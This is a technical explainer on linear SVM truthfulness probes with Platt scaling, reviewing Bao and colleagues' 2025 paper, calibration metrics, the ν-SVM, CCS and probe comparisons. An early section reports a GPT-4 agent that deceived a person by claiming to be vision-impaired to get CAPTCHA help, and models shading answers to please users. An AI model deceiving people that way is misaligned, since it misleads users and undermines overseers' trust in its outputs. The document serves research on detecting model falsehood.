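# Linear SVM probes with Platt scaling for detecting truthfulness in language models

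## What the method is and what its authors claimed

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement, or an answer to a question, is true. The probe covered here scores each statement with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws a flat boundary between two classes and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. Platt scaling then fits an S-shaped curve that turns the score into a probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this combination as a truthfulness probe, compared it with three other probes, and used it to filter a model's answers.

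### Why read activations instead of answers

The usual training of a language model doesn't reward truth as such. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can lead to false output. A model that imitates human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and a chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce compelling but false text. Human ratings don't help where the raters can't check the answer. But truth is also a useful feature for many tasks, so the same training may build internal features that track it. The paper proposes looking for those features directly.

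*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points to outputs that seem to be false for reasons other than missing information. Assistants gave more false answers when the prompt contained the biography of a less-educated user. In another case, a GPT-4 agent told a person it was a vision-impaired human to get help with a CAPTCHA, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. Activations are of interest for cases where no such note reveals the falsehood.

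*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's activations add to what its outputs already contain. It sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, then compared how often a linear classifier on the hidden states and the model's own token probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier did better on all three models, by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is more relevant here because Bao and colleagues ran their main question-answering tests on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

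A recent result narrows the case for probes further. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Much of this information was also in the model's outputs, since the gap between its scores for YES and NO gave the correct ranking 89% of the time. The scores were biased towards YES, and fitting a single cut-off on the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

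A tilt of this kind can't fully explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared candidate answers to the same question, where a constant tilt cancels out. The tasks also differ, since one involves recalling facts and the other checking short proofs. Still, researchers need to compare a probe with the model's output probabilities before they can say that internal access was necessary. Bao and colleagues compare their probes only with one another and with chance.

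### Linear probes and the truth direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries each.

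To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model: "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" (true), "The Spanish word 'con' means 'to speak'" (false). For each sentence the researcher records the activation at the final token in one chosen layer, since that position can draw on everything before it. The recorded activations and their labels then serve as training data for a separate classifier, and the language model itself stays as it was. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant,

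s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

and labels the sentence true when s(h) is above zero. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), whose interest was in what each layer of a network contributes.

The activations for which s(h) is exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to the weight vector w. If true sentences lie on one side of this surface and false ones on the other, then w, which points from the false side to the true side, is the truth direction. Bao and colleagues use the term in this sense, for a structure that a model may or may not have. Poulis and colleagues use it for whatever weight vector their training returns at a given layer, so by their definition every probe has a truth direction, however well or poorly it separates true sentences from false ones.

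Researchers disagree about whether one direction works for all kinds of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that simple true and false statements separate cleanly in larger models, and that the direction often carries over from one topic to another. But in one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis separating true from false sentences was nearly perpendicular to the axis for their negations. Poulis and colleagues found that the answer depends on the layer. Their probe for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it systematically confused true and false for negated sentences. It handled both kinds only in the middle layers.

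In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but they did little better than guessing on answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist, but training on one kind of statement may not find it. This matters a good deal for the probe in question, which was trained only on factual statements.

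### Ranking well and giving good probabilities

A probe can rank answers sensibly and still assign them bad probabilities. For example, two probes, A and B, might each sort ten answers, five of them true, into the same upper and lower groups of five.

| Group | Answers | True answers | Probability from A | Probability from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

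AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5. The ten answers make 25 pairs of one true and one false answer. The true answer scores higher in 16 pairs, lower in one, and the same in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Both probes get 0.80 because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

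Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Probe A meets this standard exactly, but Probe B gives a probability of 0.7 to each answer in a group where only one in five is true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the mismatch into one number. Bao and colleagues sort the predictions by probability, split them into N bins with equal numbers of predictions (ten bins in their experiments), and compute

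ECE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the average probability in bin i and yᵢ is the fraction of true items there. With the two groups above as bins, A scores 0 and B scores (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30. Guo and colleagues give the more common version, which cuts the probability scale into intervals of equal width and weights each bin by the number of predictions in it. The two versions agree in this small example but need not agree on real data, so ECE values from different papers are not always comparable.

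A low ECE alone is no great achievement. A probe that gave 0.5 to all ten answers would score zero on the version with equal-width bins, since half of the answers are true, and it would be useless. The Brier score covers both aspects. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false):

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability for answer i and yᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. Probe A scores 0.16. Probe B scores 0.29, which is worse than that uninformative baseline, even though it ranks the answers fairly well.

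The difference matters in selective question answering, where a system keeps the answers it judges reliable and withholds the rest. If the system keeps every answer scored above 0.5, it keeps five answers with probe A, four of them true, and all ten with probe B. Platt scaling can correct this kind of fault. It could map B's 0.9 to 0.8 and its 0.7 to 0.2 without changing the order of the answers.

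### The paper and its three questions

Yuntai Bao, Xuhong Zhang (the corresponding author), Tianyu Du, Xinkui Zhao, Zhengwen Feng, Hao Peng and Jianwei Yin wrote the paper, Peng at Zhejiang Normal University and the others at Zhejiang University. Bao and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 1 June 2025. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the work of Bao and colleagues that July in Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to its annual conference. They ask three questions:

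1. Do all language models represent truthfulness as a linear feature?
2. Are simple probes expressive enough to find the truth direction?
3. Where a truth direction exists, how does it generalise?

On the first question, they found that not every model has a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics, such as city locations and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed in all six topics on Llama-2-7B. They succeeded in four on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, in five on Llama-3.1-70B, and in all six on its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models.

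They answer yes to the second question, provided that the model represents truth distinctly. In the negation test, the differences between probes became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. The authors infer that, for capable models, the choice of probe matters less than the choice of model, which fits poorly with a claim that one probe is best.

They report broad success on the third question. Probes trained on atomic statements (sentences that make a single factual claim) did better than chance on sentences joined with "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on tasks where the prompt contains the relevant facts. Poulis and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously, saying that the probes generalised strongly to logical transformations but less well to the question-answering sets. They add that the reason for the weaker generalisation is unclear, but could be the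 range of subjects, ambiguous questions or the difficulty of the task.

### What the authors claim for the SVM

A common summary of the paper conflates two experiments in the statement that a linear SVM with Platt scaling gives the best accuracy and calibration for selective question answering.

In their first experiment, Bao and colleagues compared four probes on Llama-3.1-8B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They judged the SVM best in both classification accuracy and calibration, and gave this as their reason for using only the SVM in the later selective-answering test. In that test, accuracy rose from 55% to 64% among the answers kept, which shows that the SVM can remove some false answers. It doesn't show that the SVM is the best filter, because they tested no other probe.

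Bao and colleagues reported that, of four probes trained on atomic statements, the linear SVM with Platt scaling ranked first on two question-answering sets. They therefore chose it for a separate demonstration of answer filtering. Their abstract discusses truthfulness probes in general and does not mention the SVM. Summaries sometimes list contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, among the methods the SVM outperformed, but Bao and colleagues never ran CCS and mention it only as related work.

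### Limits the authors admit

Bao and colleagues concede that "truth" may be the wrong name for what their probes measure. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a probe probably captures some overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The probes' training data do little to separate the two, because common beliefs about the location of a city or the symbol of an element are nearly always correct. The problem would show up with popular misconceptions and with questions that no human can yet answer.

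They tested only short answers. An essay or a set of instructions can mix true and false claims, so a single probability for the whole would be hard to interpret. The largest model they tried was Llama-3.1-70B, so their conjecture about more capable models remains untested.

They also did not examine causal effects, that is, whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. This is an old gap in probing research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, a good score shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property in its predictions. Bao and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark, who altered a model's outputs by shifting its activations along the mass-mean direction (the average for true statements minus the average for false ones). That evidence concerns a different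 probe and may not transfer to the SVM's direction. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along a domain-specific direction raised a model's confidence in correct answers, while pushing along the most general truth direction made it slightly worse.

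## Training, calibrating and checking the probe

Building the probe requires labelled statements, one recorded activation per statement, an SVM fitted to those activations, and a Platt curve fitted to the SVM's scores. Bao and colleagues used standard tools throughout, but some of their settings affect what the probe measures, and they do not specify one important setting.

### The training statements

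The statements come from a collection that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler compiled in 2024 from earlier datasets. It covers six topics: the classes of animals ("The salmon is a fish"), the countries where cities are located, the symbols of chemical elements ("Thallium has the symbol Tl"), the home countries of inventors, the English meanings of Spanish words, and assorted scientific facts. Each affirmative statement has a negated counterpart with the opposite label, so "The salmon is not a fish" is labeled false. The main probe trains on both versions. The collection also includes statements joined with "and" or "or", which Bao and colleagues reserved for testing.

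They put the words "The inventor" in front of the name in statements about where an inventor such as Thomas Edison lived, because some inventors share a name with other people. They also replaced pronouns with full subjects in the "or" sentences, to match the "and" sentences.

A random 70% of the atomic statements formed the training set, and the other 30% formed the development set. A random split can put a statement about salmon in the training set and its negation in the development set, so the development score doesn't measure how well the probe handles unfamiliar subjects. Keeping all statements about a subject in the same set is safer.

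### Choosing the token and the layer

The probe reads the activation at the final token, which is the full stop in these sentences but may be the end of an answer in later use. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of a prompt with a full stop, the truth direction hardly changed in the later layers. Asking the model to judge the statement had a much larger effect. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one from the plain statement. A probe meant for one particular format is therefore best trained on activations recorded in that format.

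Bao and colleagues chose the layer before they trained any probe. At each layer they compared the distance between true and false statements with the scatter inside each group. Poulis and colleagues write the ratio as

R = (‖μ_T − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²) / (Var_T + Var_F).

Here μ_T, μ_F and μ are the mean activations of the true statements, the false statements and all statements, and Var_T and Var_F are the variances within the true and false groups. The squared differences are averaged over the entries of the activation. R is high where the two groups are far apart and each has low variance.

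The ratio peaked at layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version and at layer 33 for both versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Layer numbers start from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth of the 8B model's 32 layers. Some software lists the input embeddings as layer 0, which raises every later number by one and makes it easy to pick the wrong layer.

R only roughly predicts where a probe will work, because it treats all directions in the activation alike, while a probe can give more weight to the few that separate the classes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe ranked true sentences above false ones almost perfectly, although its direction accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the activations at layer 25.

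The best layer also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues computed R for nine kinds of statement and found peaks at different layers. When they trained a probe at every layer, sums like "37 + 15 = 52" and statements that require counting through a longer list of cities separated at much later layers than simple facts about cities, and the harder ones never separated cleanly. A layer chosen on Bao and colleagues' six topics therefore suits recalled facts, but not necessarily arithmetic or counting.

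The city probe of Poulis and colleagues also reversed true and false on negated statements in the early layers. They traced this to two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false whatever the wording, and a second direction flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more.

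Those figures are for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so they may not hold exactly for the base model that Bao and colleagues used in most of their tests. But they suggest that layer 12 is in the middle of the changeover, and that a slightly later layer might handle negation better. A more careful procedure would train a probe at every layer and compare AUROC separately on held-out affirmative and negated statements. Disk space can be a constraint, since Bao and colleagues needed about a terabyte to store the activations for all their models and datasets.

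### Fitting the SVM

For the SVM, Bao and colleagues used NuSVC, a class in scikit-learn, the Python machine-learning library. It fits what is known as a ν-SVM (ν is the Greek letter nu). Let hᵢ be the activation for statement i, and let yᵢ be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. With a linear kernel, the ν-SVM solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 0.

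The probe's score for a statement is w·hᵢ + b. A statement incurs no penalty if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least ρ. Otherwise, ξᵢ is the size of the shortfall. The term −νρ favours a large ρ and so a wide margin, while the sum penalises the shortfalls that a wide margin creates. The term ½‖w‖² prevents the fit from lowering the objective simply by scaling up all the weights. In the activation space, the margin extends ρ/‖w‖ on each side of the boundary.

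If ρ rises by a tiny amount δ while w and b stay fixed, the second term falls by νδ and the third rises by δ times the share of statements that fall short. If that share were above ν, a smaller ρ would lower the total, so the share can't exceed ν at the best solution. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* states that ν is an upper bound on the share of margin errors and a lower bound on the share of support vectors. A margin error is a statement that falls short, whether it is misclassified or merely too close to the boundary. Support vectors are the statements that determine the boundary, and they all lie on the edge of the margin or short of it.

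Bao and colleagues set ν to 0.5, the library's default. With 1,000 training statements, at most 500 can be margin errors and at least 500 must be support vectors. The margin is therefore very wide, and the direction depends on at least half of the data rather than a few borderline cases. At ν = 1, with equal numbers of true and false statements, w would point in exactly the mass-mean direction. Bao and colleagues write that their results later validated the choice of 0.5, but they report no comparison with other values.

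They leave one setting open, the kernel, which is the function an SVM uses to compare two activations. They call their SVM linear, and their argument about a truth direction requires it to be. But they mention no kernel setting, and scikit-learn's *NuSVC* defaults to the radial basis function, exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), where γ controls how quickly the similarity between two activations h and h′ fades with distance. With this default, the score depends on how close an activation is to each support vector, the boundary can curve, and no single weight vector can serve as a truth direction. Anyone reproducing the results can check the released code for `kernel="linear"`, or check whether a fitted model has the attribute `coef_`, which holds the weights and is available only with a linear kernel.

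When each activation has 4,096 entries, a hyperplane can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points fall in a special arrangement. Perfect accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence of a truth direction, and only accuracy on held-out statements can count as evidence. The scale of the entries also affects the fit, and scikit-learn strongly recommends standardising them, for example to mean 0 and variance 1. Bao and colleagues don't mention doing so. Anyone who standardises the entries must apply the training set's means and standard deviations to every new activation, and must divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation to get the direction in the original space.

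### Turning scores into probabilities

The SVM's score shows which side of the boundary a statement is on and how far away it is, but it isn't a probability. Platt scaling converts a score f with

P(true | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f + B)).

A sets the steepness of the curve and B shifts it sideways. A is negative whenever higher scores go with true statements. For example, with A = −2 and B = 0.1, a score of 0.8 gives A f + B = −1.5, and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. A score of −1 gives a probability of about 0.11.

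With these values, a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.48, and the curve crosses 0.5 at a score of 0.05. A statement with a score of 0.03 is on the true side of the SVM's boundary but gets a probability of 0.49. The library's documentation warns of such disagreements. It is best to use one rule throughout. Bao and colleagues used a probability above 0.5 as their rule when they filtered answers.

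Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve, which is exactly right if the scores of true and false statements each follow a bell curve with the same variance. For example, if there are equally many of each, the true scores centre on +1, the false scores centre on −1 and both variances are 1, then A = −2 and B = 0. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* notes that the method can do poorly when the two variances differ, as they may when one class is much rarer than the other. The training statements here are not badly unbalanced, but a set of real answers might be.

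A and B should be fitted to scores on statements that the SVM was not trained on. Training pushes the training statements towards their correct sides, so their scores separate true from false more cleanly than the scores of new statements do. A curve fitted to them would be too steep and would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Bao and colleagues avoided this with five-fold cross-validation. The procedure divides the training data into five parts, trains an SVM on four of them and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. It then fits A and B to all these scores together and trains the final SVM on the whole training set. As with the 70/30 split, it helps to keep statements about the same subject in the same part.

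The fit chooses the A and B that make the labels most likely. John Platt, who proposed the method in 1999, did not use 1 and 0 as the targets. With N₊ true and N₋ false statements, he used

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for true statements and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for false ones.

This is the same as adding one imaginary true and one imaginary false example to each class. With 50 statements in each class the targets are about 0.98 and 0.02, and with 500 they are 0.998 and 0.002. The adjustment matters when the held-out scores separate the classes perfectly. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would then always fit better, and A would have no finite best value. Perfect separation can happen with these probes, since Bao and colleagues' reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out animal statements. The steepness then depends partly on the number of training statements and not on any errors the probe has made,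 which is a reason to check its probabilities again on each new kind of question.

The way to obtain these probabilities in software has changed since Bao and colleagues wrote. NuSVC used to produce them when the user set `probability=True`. scikit-learn deprecated that option in version 1.9, which scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) dates to June 2026, and plans to remove it in version 1.11. The recommended replacement wraps the SVM in a separate calibration class:

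```python
from sklearn.svm import NuSVC
from sklearn.calibration import CalibratedClassifierCV

svm = NuSVC(nu=0.5, kernel="linear")
probe = CalibratedClassifierCV(svm, method="sigmoid", cv=5, ensemble=False)
probe.fit(H_train, y_train)               # labels: 1 = true, 0 = false
p_true = probe.predict_proba(H_new)[:, 1]
```

The option `method="sigmoid"` selects Platt scaling. According to scikit-learn, `ensemble=False` follows the same procedure as the old built-in option. The default, `ensemble=True`, keeps all five SVMs, each with its own curve, and averages their probabilities. This may be slightly more accurate, but it leaves five directions instead of one, which is awkward for studying the truth direction itself.

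### Checking against a random model

A probe with thousands of weights might create a pattern that isn't in the language model. To test this, Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, recorded its layer-12 activations for the animal statements, and trained their four probes on 70% of these activations. The probes were the SVM, the mass-mean probe, logistic regression, which fits a linear score directly to the probability of the correct label, and a small neural network. The AUROC on the remaining 30% was as follows.

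| Probe | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The probes succeed on the pretrained model and fail on the random one, so they can't separate true from false on their own and must rely on something the model learned in pretraining. That could be the truth direction, as Bao and colleagues conclude, but it could also be which words often occur together. A pretrained model learns that "salmon" and "fish" often do, and a random model doesn't, so a probe that measured only how well the words fit together would produce the same pattern of results. The test also covers only one topic at one layer.

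### Checking against negation

Negated statements can reveal a probe that relies on word association alone. "The salmon is not a fish" contains the same associated words as "The salmon is a fish" but has the opposite label, so such a probe would rank the negated statements the wrong way round.

In Bao and colleagues' negation test, probes trained on affirmative statements passed on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With Mistral-7B, which is from a different model family, they passed clearly on four topics and barely on the scientific facts. The training and test statements cover the same facts, so missing knowledge can't explain a difference in the probes' performance between the two sets.

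A topic counts as passed if the probe's AUROC is above 0.5. This low threshold also does not distinguish a probe that separates true from false statements no better than chance (AUROC of 0.5) from one that separates them very well but with the labels reversed (AUROC near 0). The AUROC for each topic is therefore much more informative than the number of topics passed.

Averaging over three trials doesn't make the SVM's results more reliable. Every trial used the same training data, and the only random step for the SVM was the five-way split for Platt scaling. Platt's curve doesn't change the order of the scores, so all three trials should give the same AUROC. Drawing different training and test statements for each trial would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

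Researchers also disagree about whether a failure to generalise is due to the probe or the language model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2024 that probes like these don't generalise to negated statements. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the language model, because the same simple probes succeed on more capable models. But they tested each model at only one layer, and Poulis and colleagues found that a probe can go from complete reversal to good performance within one model as the layer changes. The choice of layer was especially weakly supported for Llama-2-7B, since R had a peak for only one topic, the Spanish translations. The model's six failures show that the probes did not generalise at layer 12, but extending that conclusion to the whole model would require testing every layer.

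A model that fails this test could still support a usable probe. The main probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements together, which favors a direction that separates true from false statements in both groups. Training only on affirmative statements does not favor such a direction. A finished probe can be checked directly by computing its AUROC separately on the affirmative and negated statements in the development set.

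## Choosing between the SVM, logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS

The SVM, logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and CCS all score a statement with a weighted sum of its activation's entries. They differ in how they set the weights, and CCS does so without truth labels.

### What the supervised probes optimise

The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation, since its direction is the difference between the two class means, w = μ_T − μ_F. Every statement within a class counts equally toward the mean, including those that are easy to classify.

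Logistic regression and the SVM minimise a penalty on statements that the probe gets wrong or only just gets right. Let m = y·s, the label (+1 or −1) times the probe's score, so m is positive when the probe classifies the statement correctly. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)). The SVM uses the hinge loss, usually max(0, 1 − m). The ν-SVM replaces the 1 with ρ.

| m | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
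|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

The hinge and logistic losses both grow roughly linearly for statements on the wrong side of the boundary. The hinge loss is zero once the margin m reaches 1, so statements well inside the correct side don't affect the boundary. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every statement has some influence.

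If the probe gives "true" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the logistic loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Logistic regression therefore produces probabilities directly, while the SVM needs Platt scaling. But the probabilities from logistic regression can still be poor. When a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, which is easy with 4,096 entries per activation, doubling all the weights always lowers the logistic loss, so only a penalty on large weights or stopping the fit early keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Bao and colleagues name their optimiser, L-BFGS, but don't report the strength of any penalty.

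### How the SVM relates to the mass-mean probe

The ν-SVM has an equivalent formulation, called the dual, that gives each training statement a weight αᵢ. To derive it, one adds the constraints to the objective with multipliers and sets the derivatives to zero. The derivative with respect to w gives

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ hᵢ,

and the others give 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/n, Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and Σ αᵢ ≥ ν. Among all the weights that meet these conditions, the solution is the set that makes w shortest.

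At ν = 1, the n weights must add up to at least 1, but none can exceed 1/n, so each equals 1/n. The condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 then requires equal numbers of true and false statements. With n/2 of each, w = ½(μ_T − μ_F), which is the mass-mean direction.

At ν = 0.5 with balanced classes, w points from a weighted average of the false statements to a weighted average of the true ones, and no statement can have more than twice the weight it would have in an unweighted average. Fitting sets the weights to bring the two averages as close together as possible, which favours statements near the boundary. Lowering ν raises this limit on the weights. If the classes are separable, w eventually becomes the hard maximum-margin direction, which can depend on a few borderline statements.

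An example with two-dimensional activations shows how much this can matter. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activation, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds z·(1, 1). The training set has four true and four false statements, and in each class z takes the values −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A new true statement has z = −1.5, so its activation is (−0.5, −1.5).

| Probe | Direction | Score of the new true statement |
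|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, or SVM at ν = 1 | (2, 0) | −1.0 |
| SVM at ν = 0.5 | (1.2, −0.8) | 0.6 |
| Hard maximum-margin SVM | (1, −1) | 1.0 |

Only the sign of the score matters here, so the length of each direction is arbitrary. The mass-mean direction matches the truth feature exactly, but it classifies the new statement as false because the unrelated feature also shifts the score. The hard-margin direction cancels the unrelated feature's effect, and the SVM at ν = 0.5 cancels part of it.

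Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction along which one would shift an activation to turn "true" into "false". The two directions are the same when no other feature overlaps with truth, but they can otherwise differ.

Bao and colleagues chose the SVM because it maximises the margin, but at ν = 0.5 it is a compromise between the mass-mean probe and a hard-margin SVM.

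### What CCS does without labels

CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of opposites such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". One member of each pair is true, but nobody has to say which. If the probe gives the two members the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the original loss for the pair is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The confidence term, on the right, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. For a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (1.1 − 1)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of 0 by assigning 0.5 to every statement, whereas the full loss for that probe is 0.25.

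The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". If the probe in the example swapped the meanings, its probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.8 and its loss would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is lower. Schouten and Bloem use a later, symmetric confidence term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With this term, the total loss is 0.02 either way. The user still has to fix the sign, for example with a few labelled statements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests CCS and follows Burns and colleagues in reporting whichever of the two directions was more accurate on each dataset. That choice uses the labels, so the reported accuracy slightly overstates how well CCS works without them.

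CCS also needs pairs that differ in truth and in little else. The presence of "not" satisfies CCS's consistency condition, because exactly one member of each pair contains it. Burns and colleagues reduce this problem by centring the activations of the two groups separately. But CCS needs no truth labels, so it can train on questions that no human can answer. It also doesn't assume that the truth value a model represents for a statement matches the human label.

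CCS training can be unreliable, however, because the same data and settings can produce probes with very different accuracy depending on the random starting point. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. On statements about cities, every run reached about 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% when the probe read the answer token.

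Schouten and Bloem traced part of the problem with CCS to its confidence term. Confident probabilities require large scores, so the term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the main difference within the pairs. On the city statements, a probe trained with only the confidence term averaged 98%, and one trained with only the consistency term averaged 70%. But the confidence term can also lead the probe to the wrong feature. In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the most prominent contrast was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. Schouten and Bloem found this contrast by rewriting CCS as a problem that has an exact solution and needs no random start. The second direction in that solution predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

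Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS also depends heavily on the layer. A researcher can pick the layer by held-out accuracy only if some labelled data is available.

### The four-probe comparison

Bao and colleagues compared the three linear probes with a neural network that had hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units. They left out a probe that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had designed to handle negation, partly because its outputs on a set of yes/no questions closely resembled those of the mass-mean probe.

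Bao and colleagues trained all four probes on the atomic statements, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, giving 5,700 items. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers to each question from the model, so the false answers were the model's own mistakes. The MMLU prompts contained no worked examples, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three incorrect ones. The TriviaQA prompts contained 5 or 20 examples. Bao and colleagues averaged the results over three trials with different initialisations and training splits.

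The SVM was the most accurate and best calibrated probe, but Bao and colleagues published the scores only as charts, so it is hard to judge how far ahead it was. Worked examples generally raised AUROC for all the probes, and on MMLU the partly incorrect examples helped almost as much as the correct ones. More examples improved calibration only for the SVM on TriviaQA, and Bao and colleagues found the same when they repeated the test on Mistral-7B.

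Bao and colleagues also trained probes on 70% of the MMLU items and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUROC than the ones trained on simple statements, even though they were trained and tested on the same kind of question. One possible reason is that the model can't answer many of the exam questions correctly, so the labels match its activations less well than they do for simple facts. The paper did not test this explanation.

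In three further tests, the prompt contained the relevant facts. SciQ contains science questions with a supporting passage, BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and XSum contains news articles with one-sentence summaries. For XSum, Bao and colleagues contrasted accurate summaries with ones that human annotators had marked as containing invented content. The SVM had the best Brier scores across these tests. Logistic regression and the neural network varied more between trials than the SVM and mass-mean did, which Bao and colleagues attributed to unstable optimisation. That is plausible for the neural network, but logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so its variation must come from the different training splits or from a fit that stopped too early.

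### How much of the lead belongs to Platt scaling

Bao and colleagues suggest that the SVM did best because it finds the geometry of the truth direction accurately and benefits from Platt scaling. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations, but the choice of metrics allows a partial answer.

A single Platt curve doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so any advantage the SVM has in AUROC must come from its direction. Averaging several SVMs, each with its own curve, could change the ranking slightly. A fitted curve can still improve ECE and the Brier score even if the SVM's direction is no better.

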